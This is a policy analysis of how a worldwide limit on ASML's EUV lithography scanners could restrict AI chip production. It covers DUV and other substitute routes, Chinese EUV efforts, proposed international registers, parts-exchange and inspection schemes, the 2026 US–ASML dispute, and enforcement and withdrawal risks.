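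By the estimates above, replacing one EUV exposure takes 3.3 to 3.8 DUV exposures. If an immersion scanner makes about 960,000 passes a year (40% of its theoretical ceiling, as assumed earlier for Huawei), a little over two of them could replace one EUV scanner working at Patel's rate. A freeze from the end of 2026 would remove 195 EUV scanners by the end of 2028, and replacing those would take 400 to 450 immersion scanners. That is more than ASML plans to make, and fabs already need most of that output for other layers and products. The calculation applies only to 7-nanometre chips, because finer layers need more exposures.

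DUV could therefore replace only part of the missing EUV capacity for processors. Replacing EUV is easier for memory, because each wafer has only four or five EUV layers. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker without any EUV scanners, already supplies memory for some of Huawei's newest phones. This memory is about one generation behind the Samsung memory in other units in density. Phone memory differs from high-bandwidth memory, but both are DRAM.

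If memory makers moved all their AI work back to DUV, a gigawatt of chips would need about 1.2 million EUV passes instead of 2 million. The same EUV scanners could then make about two thirds more AI chips, which would make up the entire 39% shortfall from a freeze. At the same exchange rate, the switch would require about three immersion DUV scanners per gigawatt, so 25 gigawatts a year would need around 75, or seven months of ASML's current output.

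This would be difficult in practice. SK Hynix and Micron would have to sell their EUV scanners to TSMC, which would probably need ASML to move and reinstall them. A regulator could block that. Samsung, which makes both memory and processors, could do it without a sale. The extra DUV steps would also take up floor space, and Patel expects no significant new memory fabs until late 2027 or 2028. Even so, a limit that covered EUV scanners but allowed unrestricted sales of immersion scanners and used machines would leave a large gap.

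### AI chips from older fabs

Chipmakers could also use production lines that need little or no EUV. In his interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel proposed making AI chips on 7-nanometre lines if EUV ran short. He compared Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 with the much newer B100, which does about three times as many calculations per second at the same 16-bit precision. Part of that gain comes from a better design that Nvidia could reuse on the older process. He guessed that the world has about as much 7-nanometre capacity as 3-nanometre, some 150,000 wafers a month. Even if each 7-nanometre wafer were worth half as much as a 3-nanometre one, he thought the old lines might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

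Dylan Patel replied that calculations per second are a poor measure, because a large model runs on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was serving its model on 160 chips. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, between chips in the same rack at around one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. A chip made on an older process has less computing power, so the model has to spread over more chips and more of its data has to cross the slow links, which takes time and energy. As evidence, Patel put the performance gap between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips at about 20 times when they run certain Chinese models at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, although their rated speeds differ by only two or three times.

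Hopper and Blackwell use essentially the same manufacturing process, which weakens the example. The 20-fold gain came from design and networking, the kind of gain the host hoped to apply to 7-nanometre chips. Patel said that some but not all of these improvements would carry over to the older process. When the host suggested putting more chips in one package, Patel agreed that this would work at 7 nanometres and said that Huawei already does it. But larger packages run into limits on cooling, memory and networking, and 3-nanometre chips can also be packaged this way.

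The loss would also be smaller for work that can be done slowly. Patel says that Anthropic could cut the price of one of its models by a factor of four or five by running it at half the speed, but doesn't because customers want the speed. In a severe shortage, more customers would presumably accept the slower service.

The host's estimate of 50 to 100 gigawatts is too high in any case. At Rubin's rate of about 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, 1.8 million wafers a year would make about 30 gigawatts of chips, and his own 50% discount would make that equivalent to 15. The old lines are also already used for other products, and the new chips would need high-bandwidth memory, which is already scarce. Patel thought computing power might still become valuable enough to justify the higher cost and energy use. A freeze on EUV would make that more likely, and chipmakers could start as soon as they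 had a suitable design, without waiting for new scanners.

### China's machines

A rival EUV scanner must be fast and reliable as well as precise to run in a fab. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this point about Xizhi, a Chinese machine that writes patterns with an electron beam. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, gives the example of Esol, a South Korean company. He says Esol could truthfully announce that it had built an EUV source and printed a pattern, but this would mean little for commercial chipmaking.

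Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed China's most advanced effort, a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers built it, partly from old ASML parts. It produced EUV light but had made no working chips. According to Asia Times, the government wants it to make chips by 2028, though people involved thought 2030 was more realistic. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026)).

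China's EUV light sources are still weak. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's (James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a source with 90% Chinese components, but it produced only 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production (Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*).

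AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses ASML's history to estimate when China might reach volume production. It judges the Shenzhen prototype comparable to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. TSMC began 5-nanometre production with EUV 12 to 14 years later, in 2020, so the same interval from 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. The group also counts 23 years from the start of the West's commercial EUV programme in 1997 to 2020. Adding 23 years to a Chinese start in 2015 or 2021 gives 2038 to 2044. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports a similar estimate from the bank UBS, which places China about where ASML was in 2004, some 15 years before mass production with EUV.

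Both forecasts are based on one company's history. China knows which approaches worked, employs people who built the original, and has much better AI to help with the engineering than ASML had. But it has no equivalent of Zeiss and has barely started on the light-sensitive coatings that EUV needs. Volume production in the early 2030s seems possible but unlikely. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not many.

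China is further along with immersion DUV. Aishengna, a state-owned company, planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Many of the parts come from Japan, and delays there have held back production. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main Chinese machine also uses Zeiss lenses of a kind sold only to ASML. UBS expects high-volume production within two to five years, while AI Futures Project expects machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips only in the mid-2030s. Patel guesses that China could build around 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, but calls this "a shot in the dark".

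### Canon, Substrate and xLight

Canon sells a machine that prints chip patterns without EUV light. Its nanoimprint method presses a patterned mask into the coating on the wafer, like a stamp. Canon put the machine on sale in 2023, rated it for lines 14 nanometres wide, and delivered one to a research institute in Texas the next year. Because the mask touches the wafer, a trapped particle can damage the mask and spoil every later print. The method therefore suits memory chips, which can tolerate some faulty cells, better than processors.

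Substrate, an American start-up, is trying to build lithography machines that use X-rays from a particle accelerator. It showed test patterns in 2025 and hoped to make chips in its own fabs by 2028. ASML took about 14 years to get from demonstration machines to 5-nanometre production. Even at twice that speed, Substrate would not reach that stage until 2032.

xLight, also American, is developing a light source for ASML's scanners rather than a scanner of its own. A large accelerator would generate EUV light and feed it to the machines in a fab. This would do nothing for a chipmaker that could not get scanners, but it could matter a lot if governments withheld parts, because it would replace the tin source, which wears out faster than anything else in the machine. A limit that relied on withholding droplet generators would have to cover this technology too.

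### Would a restriction create competitors?

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October 2026 that limiting sales to China would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster, Stanciuc reported in November.

The usual reply is that China is building its own lithography machines regardless of export controls. Its state-backed lithography company, SMEE, was founded in 2002, and the government made domestic EUV a goal in 2015, four years before the Dutch ban. Since the end of 2025, the government has required fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, even when they could buy foreign machines.

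Dassen's argument still has some merit, because restrictions seem to have sped up Chinese efforts, though without bringing EUV close. Before the restrictions, Chinese fabs had little reason to risk their output on inferior domestic machines, so toolmakers could not learn from real production. SMEE has hardly sold any of its 90-nanometre scanners. Huawei began building up Chinese toolmakers after it lost access to TSMC in 2020. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's fab equipment purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025, according to James. But their share in lithography was only 18% in 2025, mostly for older chips and packaging, so strong demand has not overcome the technical difficulty.

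A worldwide limit would give much richer companies the same motive. TSMC, Samsung and Intel invested in ASML to keep its EUV programme going before it was profitable, and they could fund a rival in the same way. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, about 15 times SMIC's in 2024. TSMC could also let the rival test and improve its machine in a leading fab, which Chinese toolmakers have not been able to do.

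Chipmakers might buy a rival to ASML's EUV scanners even if it were so slow and expensive that nobody would consider it today. EUV scanners are such a small part of the cost of AI computing capacity that an alternative at five times the price would add only about 10% to the total.

Whether other companies got the chance to replace ASML's machines would depend on their governments. The Chinese state funds rivals to ASML because it wants more chips. Governments that had agreed to limit chip output would have reason to apply the limit to any machine that does the same job. If they did, investors would have no lawful market for a replacement. If the Netherlands imposed a limit against the wishes of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, those governments would probably finance a replacement together. They have most of the industry's money and expertise, and Japan has Nikon and Canon,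 which once competed to develop EUV machines. Their effort would threaten the limit more than China's, though they would still need a substitute for Zeiss's optics.

### Which routes would matter first

The table assumes a limit on EUV scanners alone. Where no forecaster or company has given a date, it is a rough judgement.

| Route | Earliest date for volume | Likely volume | Remaining dependence on ASML |
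|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips on existing 7-nanometre lines | 1–2 years, for a new design | work of up to 15 gigawatts a year, if the lines made nothing else | parts and service |
| Memory back to DUV | about 2028 | could free two fifths of the EUV passes that AI chips use | immersion scanners, help moving EUV scanners |
| New processor lines with DUV | 2–3 years | about one EUV scanner's worth for every two immersion scanners | immersion scanners |
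| Chinese immersion scanners | 2028–2031 (UBS) to mid-2030s (AI Futures Project) | 20 machines planned for 2027, perhaps 100 a year by 2030 | little, but needs Japanese parts and perhaps Zeiss lenses |
| Canon's nanoimprint | uncertain, memory first | small at first | none for the layers it prints |
| xLight's source | uncertain | more light for existing scanners | the scanners themselves |
| Substrate's X-ray machines | 2028 (company's aim), more likely after 2032 | unknown | none for the layers it prints |
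| Chinese EUV | late 2030s | a few machines before then | prototype uses old ASML parts |

A government could weaken the three quickest routes by adding immersion scanners to the limit. Japan would have to join, because Nikon could otherwise expand its own production of them. The limit would also affect far more than AI, because immersion scanners help make chips for phones, cars and military equipment, as Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* points out. A narrower rule could let fabs buy immersion scanners for older products but not for memory or 7-nanometre lines. But the same machine can do either job, so regulators would have to keep checking what each fab used it for.

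## How a worldwide limit could be administered and checked

Several proposals for governing AI would monitor or restrict EUV scanners, but the main ones do not specify how many machines the world should have or how to ration their parts and servicing. A regulator could build on ASML's existing practice of tracking its machines and taking back worn parts. The company's records could show how heavily each scanner was used, but not whether it was printing chips for phones or for AI.

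### What the proposals would do with EUV

The most detailed plan is a complete draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to delay superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every mental task) until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring.

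Under Article VI of the draft, the technical body would monitor plants that make AI chips or might be making them, from the printing of logic and memory to packaging and assembly. It would also track each new chip to a declared data centre. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The notes on the article suggest also monitoring EUV machines, which are a key input.

The draft is stricter about chipmaking tools than about chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment would need the Council's unanimous approval. The Council would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule by saying that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a chip plant can keep producing them for many. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips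 made each year, to stop members from building up spare capacity.

The article leaves equipment for advanced chips other than AI chips unrestricted between members. The same EUV scanner can print both kinds, so a chipmaker could say it wanted one for phone chips and then use it to print AI chips. The draft leaves several definitions to an annex, which could close this gap by treating every EUV scanner as AI equipment.

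A shorter paper from the same institute, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, rates how ready various controls are. Spotting new fabs under construction and verifying that a fab has shut down get a high rating, which means that no technical obstacle remains. Restricting equipment such as EUV machines and inspecting working fabs get a medium rating because both still need significant work.

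Barnett and colleagues also outline a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival states could check compliance from satellite images and electricity use. As a last resort, a government might impose the moratorium on its own. It is easier to verify that a fab has closed than that it is keeping to a quota, but closing most advanced fabs would also stop production of chips that nobody wants to ban.

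*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international register of equipment in three tiers. The first includes EUV scanners, Zeiss optics and Cymer lasers. The second covers masks, pellicles and certain gases and coatings, and the third covers tools for packaging and stacked memory. Companies would declare what they held and record every transfer. Separate quotas would limit the number of AI chips each country could make.

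*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the most recent of the four, assesses 20 possible controls instead of drafting a treaty. It finds that governments could already restrict chipmaking equipment and inspect fabs, but that a full system of production controls would take more work.

| Proposal | Monitoring | Limit | Shutdown | Servicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | AI chip plants and key inputs | unanimous approval for tools, optional yearly cap on AI chips | AI chip production at plants that inspectors cannot monitor | not in Article VI |
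| Barnett and colleagues | new and existing fabs | restricted equipment, possibly a cap on chips | moratorium on new AI chips | not among the listed controls |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | three-tier equipment register | national quotas for AI chips | possible penalty | loss of suppliers' support as a penalty |
| Ansari | rates it as ready now | rates full production controls as near-term | notes that others can verify one | not in its entry on chipmaking equipment |

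Only Al Ramiah and colleagues come close to proposing service as a means of control. They say governments could pressure violators by cutting off ASML's machines or "denying upstream support from vendors", but they do not say how long a fab could keep running or what would happen to its machines.

### A register and a quota

A register of EUV scanners would be short. In the spring of 2026, ASML counted 314 in use and 26 decommissioned, according to a company document seen by Bloomberg and described in TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). The total of 340 is consistent with the earlier estimate of 315 to 325 shipped by the end of 2025, plus a few months of new deliveries. Most of the machines are in a few dozen fabs. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear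 material to weapons, monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

Each entry in a register of scanners would need the machine's serial number, model, owner, location, rated wafers per hour and installed upgrades. The other rules could follow those that Scher and colleagues drafted for large clusters of AI chips. Under their draft, governments must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken and retired chips count as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. This rule would be even more useful for scanners, because a retired scanner can supply spare parts.

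The yearly quota would limit the total rated capacity of new scanners. Applying the draft treaty's unanimity rule to each delivery would be a mistake. At 65 scanners a year, the Council would have to agree more than once a week, and China, which has no ASML scanners to lose, could block every machine bound for Taiwan or Arizona. If the members agreed once a year on a total and a formula for dividing it, vetoing would be a much bigger step, so they would probably do it less often.

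Allocating the quota in proportion to each chipmaker's existing fleet would be simple but would preserve TSMC's lead. An auction would raise a lot of money. By Patel's figures, a scanner costs about $340 million and can print the chips for about $14 billion worth of AI data centres a year, so bids could go far above the normal price. Governments could use the money to compensate ASML and the countries that lost business. But the highest bidders would mostly be making AI chips, so without a separate cap on those chips, most of the new machines would go to the production the limit was meant to reduce.

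Another approach is to estimate how many advanced chips the world needs for purposes other than AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues base their chip quotas partly on the American system for controlled drugs, in which officials set yearly production from projected legitimate use. A regulator could similarly project demand for chips in phones, computers and cars. The estimate would be open to lobbying, though, and a chipmaker could still switch a scanner to making AI chips after receiving it.

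### Exchanging parts and inspecting before service

Under the exchange rule suggested earlier, a fab would get a new part only by returning the worn one. The worn part's serial number would have to match the one registered for the scanner being serviced, so that a fab could not hand in parts stripped from a retired machine. The rule would need an exception for parts destroyed in accidents.

The returned parts would also indicate how much the scanners had run:

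running hours ≈ parts returned × average life of the part

Suppose droplet generators last 1,000 hours and a fab with 20 scanners returns 150 used generators in a year. Its scanners have then run for about 150,000 hours in total, or 7,500 each, which is 86% of the year. If the fab reported that they ran only 50% of the year, inspectors would have good reason to visit. The estimate would be too low if the fab had learned to refurbish its own generators.

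A one-for-one exchange of parts would hold stocks steady without reducing output. To reduce output, the regulator could release fewer parts than came back, but even a small shortfall would have a severe effect for parts that wear out quickly. If each scanner needed eight generators a year and ASML released only 95 for every 100 returned, the number of running scanners would fall by about a third in a year (0.95⁸ is 0.66), assuming no spares and no refurbishment. The same ratio for a part that fails once every two years would cut the fleet by less than 3% in a year. A yearly quota of parts, adjusted as the fleet changed, would be easier to control than a ratio.

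Servicing could also depend on inspection. Every three months, inspectors would compare a fab's scanners with the register and read the wafer counters before clearing the fab for another three months of parts and repairs. Since some parts wear out within weeks, a fab without a large stock of spares could not refuse inspectors for long. ASML would need a legal basis for withholding repairs, which current Dutch licensing only partly provides.

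A separate inspectorate, rather than ASML's own engineers, should carry out the inspections. ASML could supply its records for the inspectorate to judge. ASML earns money from every machine it sells and services, so it has little incentive to report a good customer. Customers who knew that ASML's engineers were reporting on them would also tell the engineers less, which would make repairs harder.

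### What scanner records could show

ASML already has at least some wafer counts from its customers' machines. TechSpot reports that ASML also told officials in Washington it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in the fleet. A scanner's instructions have to specify the dose, the arrangement of fields on the wafer and which mask to load, so its logs probably contain these too. It is less clear how much of this data leaves the fab.

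| Question | Best evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is the scanner where the register says? | network connection, service visits, inspection | a lost connection may be a network fault |
| How many hours did it run? | logs, returned parts, electricity use | fabs may refurbish parts or alter logs |
| How many wafers did it expose? | wafer counter | counts passes, not finished wafers |
| Which mask did it use? | mask code in the logs | the code alone does not identify the product |
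| What was the product, and who ordered it? | the fab's production and sales records | outside the scanner's data |
| How many chips worked? | test and packaging records | outside the scanner's data |

The same number of EUV passes can produce very different numbers of finished wafers. A million passes could produce 50,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic at 20 passes each, or 200,000 to 250,000 wafers of memory at four or five. The size of the printed field would also be of little use in identifying which chips a fab is making. The largest AI processors nearly fill the 26-by-33-millimetre field, but several copies of a small phone chip can fill it too.

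Masks could connect the two sets of records. If chipmakers had to register each set of masks and the product it was for, the scanner's count for each mask code would show how many wafers of that product the fab had printed. The fab could report only codes and totals, and keep its dose settings and patterns secret. Leading chipmakers make many of their own masks, so inspectors would also need access to their mask shops. Inspectors could check some of the declarations by examining finished wafers.

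Inspectors could catch widespread false reporting by checking a random sample of scanners. If a tenth of 340 scanners had false records, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. This assumes that inspectors can recognise a false record.

No wafer counter will be completely tamper-proof against a chipmaker with its own engineers and years of access to the machine. Ansari argues that the realistic aim for controls built into AI chips is to make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The same standard would suit scanners. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already relies on more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. A system with a sealed counter on each of 340 scanners would be much smaller.

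### The June 2026 dispute

In June 2026 ASML had to show that none of its EUV scanners was in China. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told its executives that Washington believed one could be operating there (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, citing Bloomberg). ASML denied this and said it had sent China no component, module or equipment specially designed for an EUV machine (trend.at, 2026, *ASML weist US-Bedenken über Chip-Anlage für China zurück*, citing Reuters).

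After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML circulated the document with the count of 314 and 26 among officials in Washington. According to the document, none of the machines were in China, and customers could not move one without ASML's involvement because of the special handling required. ASML also argues that a machine could hardly be moved or run unnoticed, because it weighs about 180 tonnes, is the size of a school bus and needs constant servicing.

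The American officials published much less. They said anonymously that ASML was not acting in good faith and had sent EUV-related equipment to China. TechSpot reports that this included specialised transport equipment. The officials did not say they had proof of a working machine there, and they declined to show their evidence because it was sensitive. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's questions about proof. Gilli and colleagues knew of no public evidence in late July, and nothing published since seems to have settled the matter.

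On the public evidence, ASML's account is more convincing for complete, working scanners. But the count, the monitoring system and the claim about handling all came from ASML, which the officials already distrusted, so a register kept by the company could not resolve their doubts. Independent inspectors could have visited the machines. They would have needed to check all 340, because a random tenth would include a single missing scanner only 10% of the time, but with so few sites this might have taken weeks rather than years.

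Al Ramiah and colleagues should probably have started with the 26 decommissioned machines. A scanner that is already disconnected cannot set off an alarm by losing its connection, and its parts are easier to move than the whole machine. A list of complete ASML scanners would also miss the prototype in Shenzhen that Reuters described, which contains old ASML parts. A register would therefore have to track the main modules as well, which the first tier of their list would partly do.

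The accusation concerned a ban, which even one machine would seriously breach. A limit on world output can tolerate more error, since one missing scanner is only 0.3% of the fleet. That scanner could still matter a great deal if engineers used it as a model to copy.

### Limiting AI chips without limiting phones

Because AI companies can usually outbid other buyers of EUV time, a limit on scanners alone could mainly reduce the supply of other products. Suppose governments cut EUV output by half when AI chips use 25% of it. If AI companies kept their full supply, all other products combined would lose two thirds of their EUV supply.

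Checks later in production would target AI chips much more selectively. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors can recognise today's AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. They suggest monitoring that memory, the logic dies and the packaging along with EUV machines. Epoch AI's figures support this choice, since AI chips use most high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging but only a small share of advanced logic wafers.

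The case for limiting EUV scanners is that nobody could quickly build a secret supply of them. Companies can add packaging capacity faster than EUV capacity, and probably hide it more easily. If the rules on memory covered only the stacked kind, designers might switch to other kinds, with some loss of performance.

The two controls would therefore work best together. A cap at the packaging stage would set the number of AI chips in normal times, and the limit on scanners would set the maximum output if the cap failed. If every scanner printed only AI chips, 300 machines could produce about 86 gigawatts of AI chips a year, and the 495 that ASML's plan implies for the end of 2028 could produce about 141. With both controls in place, governments could leave phone makers most of the existing EUV capacity.

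### Consent and credible threats

A severe cut would most harm Taiwan and South Korea, where most of the machines are, and inspectors could not work there without their governments' consent. It would also hurt American chip designers and ASML. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They expect the United States and China together could persuade most other countries to join, partly by offering members access to AI chips and infrastructure.

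One proposed precedent for Taiwan is its treatment under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the United States. The precedent is useful for getting inspectors into fabs, but it is less persuasive as evidence that Taiwan would accept a cut in chip production, because giving up nuclear weapons did not mean shrinking its most important industry.

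A limit that only slowed growth would be much easier to accept than one that closed working lines. Existing fabs would keep their machines, parts and customers, and a separate cap on AI chips would spare most other products. Payments from a scanner auction could compensate for some of the lost growth. Taiwan would not have to explain factory closures, but it might still refuse because it would be giving up part of the world's fastest-growing chip market.

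Ending service to TSMC would damage the world economy so much that TSMC might reasonably doubt anyone would do it. A smaller penalty can be a better deterrent if the chipmaker thinks it is more likely to be imposed. To use invented numbers, suppose that losing all service would cost a chipmaker $100 billion, but it thinks there is only a 5% chance of governments going through with it. The expected loss is $5 billion. If losing its next ten scanners would cost $10 billion and it thinks the chance of this is 80%, the expected loss is $8 billion.

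Penalties could start with pausing upgrades, then progress to withholding new scanners and then to reducing the supply of parts. Governments could redirect the withheld scanners to chipmakers that had complied, which would keep world supply about the same and give the violator's competitors a reason to demand enforcement. ASML could still withdraw all service from a chipmaker that had stopped cooperating altogether.

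The system would also need a rule about who decides when to withhold parts or service. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that concentrates the power to disable AI chips remotely, and describes shared authority as one possible answer that nobody has yet designed in detail. States could object to concentrated power over ASML's service for the same reason. But if the United States, China and the Netherlands all had to agree before ASML withheld a part, chipmakers would have less reason to fear a penalty, because any one of the three could block it. A compromise would be to apply the early penalties automatically after a failed inspection unless a vote stopped them, and to require broad agreement only for ending service.

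### If the agreement collapses

Scanners delivered under an agreement would still work after it ended. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about a country that joins, builds up its chip industry and then leaves, so their Council would consider the risk of withdrawal before approving any equipment. This precaution would apply to new machines, but not to the hundreds already in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

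Chipmakers' continued dependence on ASML would provide some protection if a country left the agreement. If a chipmaking country left and the suppliers stayed, they could withhold parts, and the country's output would fall at a rate that depended on its stocks and repair skills. Withholding parts and service would not protect against the United States or the Netherlands leaving, because the suppliers would no longer be united and ASML might resume normal service to everyone.

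Rules about how fabs use their existing machines would lose their effect as soon as chipmakers stopped following them. A limit on new machines would have a more lasting effect, unless ASML had kept building and storing scanners. After a freeze in 2027 and 2028, ASML would need nearly two years at its planned 2028 rate to build the 195 scanners that the freeze had blocked, and more time to install them.

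The agreement should avoid creating a reserve of idle scanners, because a hundred in storage could print nearly 30 gigawatts of AI chips a year once fabs brought them back into use. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. Scrapping scanners would reduce the gain from withdrawing from the agreement, but it would destroy machines worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, and chipmakers would fight it much harder than a limit on growth.

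An agreement could also weaken over time even if everyone kept it. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, and forecasts put Chinese mass production with EUV in the late 2030s. Ansari warns that controls of this kind depend on advanced chipmaking staying concentrated in a few companies. The register would need to cover equivalent machines from any maker, and inspectors would need to watch for new fabs. If a second supplier were outside the agreement, governments could not control its machines by withholding ASML's parts and service, and would have to rely on inspections and on limits at the memory and packaging stages.
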